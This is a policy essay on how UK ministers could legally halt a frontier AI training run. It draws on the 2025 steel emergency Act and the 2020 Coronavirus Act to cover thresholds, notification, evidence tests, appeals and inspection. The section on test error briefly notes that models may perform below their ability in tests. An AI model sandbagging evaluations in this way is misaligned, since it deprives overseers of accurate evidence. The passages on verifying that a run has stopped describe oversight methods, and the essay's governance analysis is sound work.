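The government published the bill at about 9.30 that morning. MPs met at 11am, had until noon to propose amendments and stopped debating at 2pm, according to Hansard's *House of Commons* (2025). By 2.04pm they had passed the bill and suspended the sitting to wait for the Lords, who had started their own debate at noon, before the bill reached them. Both Houses had approved it unopposed by 5.34pm, according to LBC's *Parliament approves emergency powers to take control of Scunthorpe steelworks* (2025). It became law the same day. Late that evening, a government source said the Business Secretary,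 Jonathan Reynolds, had already sent the company instructions, according to the news report *Emergency bill to protect British Steel becomes law*.

The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 lets the Secretary of State direct a steelmaker that has stopped using assets in England, or might stop, if their continued use is in the public interest. Directions can cover how the company uses the assets, whom it appoints and what it pays for. If the company disobeys or seems likely to, ministers can enter the site by force and do anything with the assets that the company could do.

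The Act has few safeguards. Ministers can give directions only to secure the "continued and safe use" of the assets, and either House can annul the regulations on compensation. Reynolds promised to update MPs every four working weeks. But the Act has no expiry date, which the government argued would weaken its bargaining position. MPs tabled amendments to add one, but time for debate ran out before the Commons could vote on them. Parallel Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill Debate* (2025) shows that Lord Hunt of Wirral proposed a one-year limit in the Lords. PoliticsHome's *Bill To Save British Steel Passes In One Day* (2025) reported that the Lords' sunset amendment was later withdrawn so that the bill could pass.

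Conservative MPs complained that they had seen the bill only 90 minutes before the sitting, although British Steel had announced its closure plans 16 days earlier, when Parliament was sitting. They also objected that the bill had no impact assessment. According to the Department for Business and Trade, the government published one in January 2026, nine months after the Act passed. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* calls some of what the Act allows "disguised legislation" that escapes parliamentary scrutiny.

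Reynolds told MPs that the bill broadly replicated what the Civil Contingencies Act would have allowed, without ministers having to meet that Act's threshold. The industry minister wrongly said the threshold required a risk of death; damage to property or disruption of energy supplies can also count. Even so, ministers doubted that they could meet the threshold and asked Parliament for a new law instead. They might well do the same over a training run.

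Ten months later, the directions given under the temporary powers were still in force and the government had spent about £370 million. Ministers used a slower bill to take ownership of the company. They introduced it on 14 May 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill 2026-27*, 2026), and it became law on 15 July (UK Parliament, *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026*, 2026). Unlike the emergency Act, it had an expiry provision, which peers had time to tighten.

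### The Coronavirus Act: six days in March 2020

The government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on Thursday 19 March 2020. The Commons passed it on Monday 23 March, after a single day of debate, and the Lords passed it on Wednesday 25 March, when it became law. It was more than 300 pages long, while the steel Act has ten sections.

The Act let ministers ban gatherings, close premises and postpone elections. It also let officials detain people who might be infectious, and made it easier for retired doctors and nurses to return to work. Most of its temporary powers expired after two years. Ministers had to report on them every two months, and the Commons could vote every six months on whether to keep them. MPs pressed the government into adding the six-monthly vote while the bill was going through Parliament. Even a few days of scrutiny can add a safeguard that a bill passed in one day would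 lack.

The House of Lords Constitution Committee accepted that the pandemic justified such significant measures. Critics later complained that the six-monthly vote was all or nothing, and that the first one followed only 90 minutes of debate. The police, who had almost no time to learn the new law, also misapplied it. In May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed 44 charges under the Act and found them all wrong, because the police had used a power over potentially infectious people against people with no sign of infection.

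### Clauses for a one-day Act on training

The steel Act would be a good model because it gives ministers control over how a company uses its equipment. The main difference is that ministers would be ordering the company to stop using it, not to keep using it.

| Clause | Steel Act 2025 | Act to stop a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Manufacturing steel | Adjusting a model's weights, above a set amount of computation |
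| Who must obey | The steelmaker and its managers | The developer, the operator of the chips, and their managers |
| Directions | Keep using the assets, safely | Stop the run, freeze the weights and do not resume anywhere |
| Entry | By force if the company disobeys or may disobey | The same, with access to logs and storage for named technical staff |
| Penalties | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both; injunctions | The same, plus a daily penalty higher than the cost of idle chips |
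| Compensation | Ministers may pay it | Payment for idle chips, and protection for the operator against contract claims |
| Expiry | None | Six months, unless both Houses renew it, with a rule on what happens to the frozen weights |
| Territory | Assets in England | The whole UK, and the conduct of UK companies and nationals abroad |

In case A, the daily penalty would have to exceed £3.6 million, the assumed cost of leaving the chips idle for a day. Compensation for the remaining 70 days could reach £252 million, and MPs would want to know that before voting.

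The definition would be the hardest clause to write quickly, because the bill could not simply name the company. Reynolds told MPs that a bill about British Steel alone would have been a hybrid bill, meaning one that treats a particular private interest differently from others of the same kind. Hybrid bills go through a much slower procedure in which those affected can petition Parliament. The steel Act therefore applies to any business that makes steel.

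Westminster Brief records that a minister defended a similarly broad definition in the debates on the 2026 nationalisation bill, arguing that companies could restructure to escape a narrow one. A broad definition does little harm in steel because Britain has few steelmakers. But an Act on training would need a threshold, because thousands of university projects and small companies adjust model weights.

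A threshold is easy to get wrong. Suppose the bill covered any run that "has used" more than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. By day 20 the run in case A has used roughly four times as much, about 8 × 10²⁵, so the Act would not apply to it until about day 25. Adding "or is likely to use" would solve that problem. The bill would also have to count the computation already used to produce a checkpoint. Otherwise the company could stop and start a "new" run from the same weights, with the count back at zero. Good drafters would probably catch both mistakes in a week but might miss them overnight, and MPs would have no chance to catch them in a committee stage with no debate.

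### From first warning to a stopped run

Suppose again that AISI tests a checkpoint on day 18 of case A and finds that the model can break into the power grid's control systems. Parliament is in recess.

1. On day 19 ministers check the result and ask the company to pause. It refuses.
2. On day 20 they decide to legislate, the Speaker recalls the Commons for day 22, and lawyers start drafting.
3. On day 22 both Houses pass the bill. The company receives a direction that night, saves a checkpoint and stops.
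4. On day 23 inspectors confirm that the run has stopped.

The run would end four days after the warning, with 24% of the planned computation done. If Parliament were already sitting, ministers might save a day. But this schedule assumes that they decide almost at once, and they took much longer in both precedents.

| Precedent | Time to become law | Equivalent day in case A | Share of the run done |
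|---|---|---|---|
| Steel Act 2025, from the announced closure plans | 16 days | 34 | 38% |
| Coronavirus Act 2020, from the first confirmed UK cases | 54 days | 72 | 80% |
| Steel nationalisation Act 2026, from the bill's introduction | 62 days | 80 | 89% |

Parliament took one of the 16 days in the first case and six of the 54 in the second. Nearly all the delay came before ministers introduced a bill.

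Recalling Parliament also warns the company. On the morning of the steel debate, Jingye executives reportedly tried to get into the steelworks, and an MP told the Commons of reports that workers and police had turned them away. Nobody can guard a data centre's network connection in the same way, so ministers would be wise to use a control order to ban any transfer of the weights abroad before they announced the recall. The new Act could forbid the company to resume training from a copy in Norway, but it could not fairly punish the company for having made that copy when doing so was legal.

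### What speed cannot supply

The threat to the Scunthorpe steelworks was widely known. The company had announced its plans, the local MP had been raising the problem for months, and a television report on 4 April had shown that the furnaces might be days from closing. A training run can go on in an ordinary-looking data centre with a small staff, and no general law requires the developer to tell the government, so ministers might not know they had a reason to recall Parliament.

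The government would also need people who could confirm that the run had stopped. At the Scunthorpe steelworks, it was fairly obvious whether a furnace was hot, and the workers wanted the government to succeed, whereas the engineers in case A might not. If the whole site shut down, an electricity meter would be enough to confirm it. But if other customers shared the chips, a meter could not distinguish training from other work, and somebody would have to read the system's logs and trace every copy of the weights. AISI's main expertise is in testing models, so it might have to borrow people who know how to run a large cluster.

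Ministers can't count on political agreement either. The steel bill passed in a day because nobody voted against it. An AI company would dispute the test results, and ministers might be unable to publish them without helping attackers. If the company had an American parent, the US government might object too. Peers who doubted the evidence could refuse to suspend the 1715 rule, and that alone would delay the bill by days.

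Even a perfect Act would have limited reach. It would work well against a foreign lab that rents British chips (case B), and it could bind a British start-up that trains abroad (case C). But it would only delay Google DeepMind, and it could do almost nothing about a foreign lab that trains on foreign chips (case D).

### A bill drafted in advance

Supporters of the emergency route can reply that ministers could work from a bill drafted in advance. The Coronavirus Act drew on a pandemic flu bill that officials had drafted after Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for an outbreak. That is largely why the government could produce more than 300 pages so quickly.

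Drafting a bill on training in advance would save perhaps a day in case A. More importantly, it would give engineers and lawyers time to look for gaps in the definition, and the government time to choose and train inspectors. Publishing the draft would be better than keeping it secret. In 2009 the Constitution Committee strongly supported scrutiny of fast-tracked bills before their introduction, and recommended that such laws should normally have an expiry date. Developers would learn from a published draft where the threshold lay, and some might stay just below it or train abroad, but they could do the same under any law. Officials would also have to revise the threshold regularly as training methods changed.

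However, a draft wouldn't reveal hidden runs or shorten the time ministers take to decide. And if it were good enough to pass in a day during a crisis, ministers would find it hard to explain why Parliament shouldn't pass it now, with time to amend it.

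## The promised frontier AI bill and what a power to stop training would need

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised a law on frontier AI, but the government still hasn't introduced a bill or published a draft. Ministers and journalists said the planned bill would require developers to let AISI test their models, and their accounts don't mention a power to stop a training run. If Parliament had passed that bill, a minister facing case A, where a UK company is on day 20 of a 90-day run, might have had better evidence but probably no power to order a halt.

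### How the bill disappeared

In February 2024, before Labour took office, the Conservatives said they would consider binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, according to Computer Weekly, and accepted that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk". The Commons science committee asked what would trigger legislation and suggested a model's performance or the computing power used to train it, but British law still has no such trigger.

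Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative plans, referred to requirements on "those working to develop" such models. That wording was broad enough to cover training, but the list of bills published with the speech included no AI bill.

The bill officials later prepared was narrow. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that it would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and put AISI at arm's length from ministers. The Guardian later reported that companies would have had to hand over their models to AISI for testing. The test results could have supported a halt order, because they are the evidence ministers would most need under the existing powers. But that depended on whether the duty covered a model still in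 training or only one ready for release, and the government never said publicly which it would be.

Ministers meant to introduce the bill within months of taking office. The Guardian reported that they delayed it in early 2025 to align with the new Trump administration, and that in June Kyle postponed it by at least a year in favour of a bigger bill that would also cover copyright. In a Lords debate in January 2026, a speaker complained that companies had to prepare for possibly heavy-handed rules while being "left in a state of flux" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A parliamentary question in April concerned requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive abilities. Narayan replied that regulation should nearly always apply when people use an AI system, according to Parallel Parliament. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include the bill.

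Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and abolished the technology department within days (Koopman, 2026, *'Phenomenal waste of time'*). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes responsibility for technology policy as scattered across government. Narayan now attends cabinet, but his post spans the Cabinet Office and the business department, so there is no longer an obvious department to lead a frontier AI bill.

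Pressure for a law grew in September. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for an AI safety law and an oversight body with real powers. The next day, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to back Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would have to cover development, so this proposal came closer to regulating training than the government's own bill had. The government said a ban wasn't the right approach. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

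Around the same time, he told an audience at the Labour conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model here. He therefore wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that the minister was overstating the law. Training on owned or licensed material is lawful, and copying without permission normally leads to a civil claim, not a ban.

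The measures announced on 12 October did not include a frontier AI bill. Apart from the possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, Narayan announced plans for responding to serious incidents with AI agents, work on verifying developers' claims, and more use of AI in the government's own cyber defences. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, reporting to the prime minister, would lead the wider work. In a speech that day, Narayan promised both to "legislate wherever necessary" and not to "look to law alone".

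By the end of November, the government's description of the danger had changed more than its plans. In an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham read MPs a letter from AISI, which believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He proposed four principles for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which he hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The first is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but it did not promise a new law that would let a British minister step in during training.

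On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, now Business Secretary, rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed such a law (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, which was the core of the bill his party had planned in 2024.

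### The Commons committee's ten gaps

Reynolds was rejecting, among other things, the conclusions of *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published on 18 November. The committee examines his department, and Labour MPs have a majority on it.

The inquiry opened on 13 October with three panels. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before hearing from AISI and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Byrne said afterwards that Parliament could not allow companies "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

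The report found ten gaps in British law. Several concern information: the state has no statutory right of access to models, no independent party has to verify developers' safety claims, and developers have no duty to report incidents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". This disagreement is the problem in case A, where AISI thinks the checkpoint is dangerous and the company doesn't.

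The committee's report treats training and the power to stop as separate gaps. One gap is weak controls on training, on the use of unreleased models inside a company, and on containment. Another, under the heading "Power to stop", is the lack of powers "to restrict or halt deployment". If Parliament filled only the second gap as the summary words it, a minister could keep a finished model off the market but couldn't stop the company in case A from finishing its training. A power to halt training would have to come from filling the first gap. Controls on containment might not provide it, because containment can simply mean keeping a model inside a secure environment, where the developer can go on training it. A bill based on the report would need to name training in the stop power itself.

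The committee recommends action on every gap and thinks Britain may need five approaches at once: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm could be backed by a power to halt training, provided that the duty covered dangers arising before release. The Health and Safety at Work Act already combines a general duty with a power for inspectors to stop dangerous work immediately.

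The government normally responds to a select committee within two months, so its formal response is due in January 2027. Burnham's four principles overlap with the report, as Byrne told him. Reynolds's interview suggests that the government will accept much of the committee's account of the risks but decline to legislate on them.

### An emergency power or a standing one

Parliament could give ministers a power for use only in a crisis, or set up permanent oversight of large runs that includes a power to stop them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, proposed emergency powers in 2025. A crisis power is easier to pass because it leaves ordinary business alone, and ministers could say they hoped never to use it.

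An emergency power over training would still need a different trigger from the one in the Civil Contingencies Act. If it required an emergency to be occurring or about to occur, the company in case A would again argue that the harm is at least ten weeks away. Ministers would also need some other way to learn that a run exists. A standing system costs more and annoys more people, but it provides the information ministers would need to use an emergency power. The sensible design is probably a light standing duty to notify, with a stop power that ministers rarely use.

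Foreign legislation offers only partial precedents for a power to stop training. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but this power covers the model's supply rather than its training. California's legislature came closer in 2024 with the bill SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down the training of their largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Two years later he was promoting an expert panel's recommendations, including a kill switch that would also apply to dangerous releases rather than to training (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

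### Which runs the power covers

A threshold based on computation is the simplest to apply, because the developer can calculate a run's total before starting and the figure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, while SB 1047 used 10²⁶ together with a test based on cost. The run in case A would pass 10²⁵ operations on day 3 and 10²⁶ around day 25.

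The choice of threshold matters most for universities and small companies. Isambard-AI, the fastest public machine in the country, would need about six and a half weeks at full capacity to reach 10²⁵ operations, so the lower threshold could cover a large academic project. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 15 months, and no academic project is likely to get that much time on the machine. The higher threshold would therefore exclude British universities for now and still cover case A.

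But a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed to get the same result from a language model falls to roughly a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a law with the higher threshold would no longer cover it. The bill could let ministers change the figure by regulations, subject to a vote in both Houses because lowering it would bring more companies under the law.

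A threshold based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely than one based on computation. It would also catch a small model that had learned its skills from a large one's answers, which can take far less computation. But nobody knows what a model can do until they test it, and the company needs to know on the first day of training whether the law applies. One workable answer is to use computation to decide who must notify, and let the minister apply the law to a smaller run if a test shows that the model has a listed ability, such as breaking into power-grid control systems.

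### Who has to tell the government

The main duty to notify should fall on the developer, which knows most about the run, and should apply before training starts. The EU's rule gives a developer up to two weeks after it crosses the threshold or learns that it will. If a British law set the threshold at 10²⁶ and counted the two weeks only from the crossing, the government might first hear of case A on day 39, when the company had done 43% of the run. Notice 30 days before the start would give AISI time to agree a schedule of tests. This would be a small burden on the company, since it plans a run of that size months ahead.

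Some developers won't notify, particularly foreign ones in case B. A second duty could therefore fall on whoever rents out the chips. The operator can't see what its customer is computing, but it can work out an upper limit:

Maximum computation = number of chips × top speed of each chip × time

13,000 Nvidia H100s, each running constantly at about 990 trillion operations a second, would perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The law could require data centre operators to report any customer who rents at least that much capacity, counting linked companies as one. Nscale's planned site at Loughton, with 23,000 newer and faster chips, could host such a customer. Few other British sites could, so the rule would create little paperwork.

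Many reports from operators would be false leads, because a company that serves a popular chatbot to millions of people may rent as many chips as one that trains a model. Officials could use the reports only to decide which companies to question.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

The bill could give the power to stop training to a minister, AISI, a new regulator or a judge. The committee says that decisions about acceptable risk must "ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". A minister can also see secret intelligence and talk to the US government. But ministers may act for political reasons, or fail to act because they want the investment.

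AISI knows far more about the models. But developers give it access voluntarily, and might be less frank with an institute that could halt their training runs at short notice. Giving the decision to a new regulator would protect that relationship to some extent, though the regulator would take years to build up its staff. The bill could also limit a minister's discretion by requiring a senior judge to approve the decision, as the Investigatory Powers Act does for warrants. Approval would add about a day, but in an emergency the judge could review the order afterwards.

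The Act should specify which minister holds the power. Most statutory powers belong to "the Secretary of State", but the AI minister speaks for the Cabinet Office, which a Secretary of State doesn't normally lead. The government has already had to propose an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with this problem.

The evidence test is harder to get right than any of these. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are and how likely they are. Ministers could never meet a test that required proof that a model would cause a catastrophe, but one that required only that they were worried would let them stop almost any training run.

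A two-stage power would help, as in the National Security and Investment Act. Ministers could pause a run for 14 days if they reasonably suspected that the model had a listed dangerous ability, or soon would, and that the company's safeguards were inadequate. To stop the run for longer, they would have to show both points on the balance of probabilities. At neither stage would they have to show that an attack was about to happen. In case A, AISI's test on day 18 would justify a pause on day 19, and ministers would have until day 33 to test the checkpoint properly.

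The law could also allow the short pause when a company refuses testing. Otherwise a company could avoid a pause by keeping AISI out.

Tests can be wrong in both directions. A model may perform below its ability in a test, or show an ability in the laboratory that it could never use in the world. As an invented example, suppose that Britain one day hosts 20 large runs a year and one of them is dangerous. If the tests flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, they will flag on average 0.8 dangerous runs and 1.9 harmless ones a year, so about 70% of the pauses would stop harmless runs. Any test for a rare danger has this problem, which is a good reason to keep the first pause short.

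### Appeal and compensation

An appeal shouldn't suspend the order. If it did, the company in case A could train throughout the proceedings, as it could during an appeal against an ordinary data protection notice. In return, the company should get a hearing within about a week.

Parliament would have to decide what the court can review. Judicial review is quick and familiar, but the judge won't usually decide whether the model is dangerous. A specialist tribunal could examine the test results itself and replace the minister's decision with its own. That would be fairer to the company and might lead to better decisions, but the tribunal might overrule a minister on national security. Some evidence would have to be secret, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into the grid would help attackers. British courts already appoint a security-cleared lawyer in such cases to represent the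 excluded party's interests, which gives that party some protection but is a poor substitute for seeing the evidence.

Compensation would be small relative to the size of the companies, but it could exceed AISI's whole annual budget of £80 million. At case A's assumed £3.6 million a day, a 14-day pause would cost about £50 million. If every false alarm in the example above paused a run of that size, compensation would total about £96 million a year. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, gave the figure for AISI's budget in a speech covered in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

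There are decent arguments for making the developer bear the cost of a pause. The developer chose to build something hazardous, and a factory owner is not compensated when an inspector shuts down a dangerous machine. A state that pays for every pause may also hesitate to order one. But a developer who expects to lose £50 million through a false alarm has a strong reason to conceal a bad test result or train elsewhere.

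Parliament could let a company recover the cost of its idle chips if the model turned out to be safe and the company had notified on time, allowed testing and obeyed the order. A company that hid the run would get nothing. No company should recover the profits it hoped to make from being first to market, because nobody could estimate them sensibly.

### Checking that a run has stopped

A halt order would achieve little without people who can enter a data centre and understand what they find. Narayan opened his October speech with a similar case, the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them.

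At a shared site, where a full shutdown would cut off hospitals or banks, inspectors could not rely on the logs alone, because the company may have altered them. They could also measure the traffic between chips, because thousands of chips constantly exchange updates during ordinary large-scale training but communicate much less when answering customers' questions. Limiting that traffic might stop a run and leave the other services working. However, some reinforcement learning consists mostly of a model attempting tasks on separate groups of chips, so light traffic wouldn't prove that training had stopped.

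Chips that can reliably report the computations they have run would work better in the long run. The government said in October that it would explore how British hardware expertise could help verify claims about AI development. For now, the law should give inspectors a right to install monitoring equipment and leave the technical details to regulations.

The inspectors would also need to account for the checkpoints. The notification could require the company to list where it keeps copies of them and to keep a tamper-evident record of any that leave the site. If the company had already sent a copy to Norway, inspectors in Essex could at least find out, and the order could forbid the company to use it.

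### Reach over foreign labs and London staff

In case B, the Act could bind the British firm that rents out the chips and protect it from contract claims, just as emergency regulations could. A duty on the foreign lab would help stop it from resuming elsewhere, but only if the lab had staff, assets or customers in the UK.

Case C involves a harder choice. A law limited to chips in Britain would be easier to defend abroad but very easy to avoid, since a London start-up could rent a cluster in Iowa. Like the National Security and Investment Act, the new Act could instead cover the conduct of UK companies abroad, which would catch a company such as Ineffable Intelligence wherever its chips were. Binding individual researchers as well would cover the London staff of an American parent, but the parent could hand the work to colleagues in California, and some of the researchers would probably follow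 it. The gain in safety seems too small to justify criminalising people for doing their jobs, at least unless the US agreed to stop the same run.

### Would a law cost Britain access to foreign models?

Reynolds's objection is serious because Britain depends on American models, including for its own defence against AI-enabled attacks. If a British law required a long test before release, a developer might release the model everywhere else first. Developers have already delayed British releases. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, but not in the UK or the EU, and British users waited about twelve weeks. Meta's AI assistant reached Britain about a year after its American launch.

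Britain had no AI Act during either delay, so going without one doesn't guarantee prompt access. Both products eventually arrived, and both were consumer products. A delay to a video generator does less damage than a delay to a model that finds flaws in hospital software. In June 2026 Britain lost access to Fable 5 altogether because of an American order, with no British law involved.

More importantly, the objection is mainly to rules on release. A halt order for runs on chips in Britain would not affect an American lab that trained its model in Texas and sold it in London, although a power that covered case C might affect an American lab with staff in the UK. Reynolds could accept a stop power without accepting compulsory testing before release, but he doesn't seem to have addressed this narrower proposal.

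According to Constantin, the Guardian reported that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is set up. That access is fragile. Narayan told MPs in October that the government had been working with the labs and the US government to retain it. If developers came to see AISI as the first step towards a halt order, they might give it less access. Parliament could reduce the risk by keeping AISI's voluntary tests of foreign models separate from compulsory tests of British runs, but the same experts would probably do both.

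Byrne replied to Reynolds, correctly, that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That suggests a stronger power: Britain could bar a developer from selling here unless it let its training be inspected anywhere in the world. Such a rule might have some effect on case D. It would also face the access problem, because a lab could decide that a market of about 70 million people wasn't worth the inspections. The EU, a much larger market, has imposed duties on frontier developers since August 2025 without driving them out. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that Britain could do the same alone.

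### Would it change anything, and would investors leave?

Reynolds also argued that a country is no better off with rules and no developers than with developers and no rules. He is right that a British law would miss nearly all of today's frontier runs. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global limits, but that it needs the support of the US and China.

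Yet a law that covers few runs also imposes little burden. It is much easier to pass before British data centres host frontier training than after a company has spent billions on a run and employs thousands of voters. The sites now in planning could host such training by 2030. Britain would also find it awkward to ask other countries to accept that humans must be able to intervene in AI development if it had no clear legal power to do so itself. An international agreement would need domestic laws to implement it, and a tested British law could serve as a template.

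The objection that the law would deter investors is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is nobody to regulate. If no developer is going to train frontier models in Britain, a stop power can't drive that training away. Anyone who raises the investment objection must think that frontier training might come to Britain, and in that case ministers may one day need to stop a run.

Still, investors might overreact to a narrow law. A company planning a data centre wants to use it for 15 years or more, and may not believe a promise that the threshold will stay high. OpenAI mentioned regulation as well as energy costs when it paused Stargate UK. The best answer is probably a precise law with compensation, because the present uncertainty is also a problem for developers, who can't tell whether ministers would leave them alone or try to stretch a takeover law to cover their chips. In a Lords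 debate in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a speaker rejected the idea of a choice between regulation and innovation and called for "right-sized" rules.

Some developers want rules too. Burnham told MPs he had the impression from people in the labs that they thought intervention was needed, and Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Large companies have a commercial interest in supporting rules because they can afford compliance better than their smaller rivals. A high threshold would solve most of that problem by exempting smaller rivals until they could afford a frontier run.
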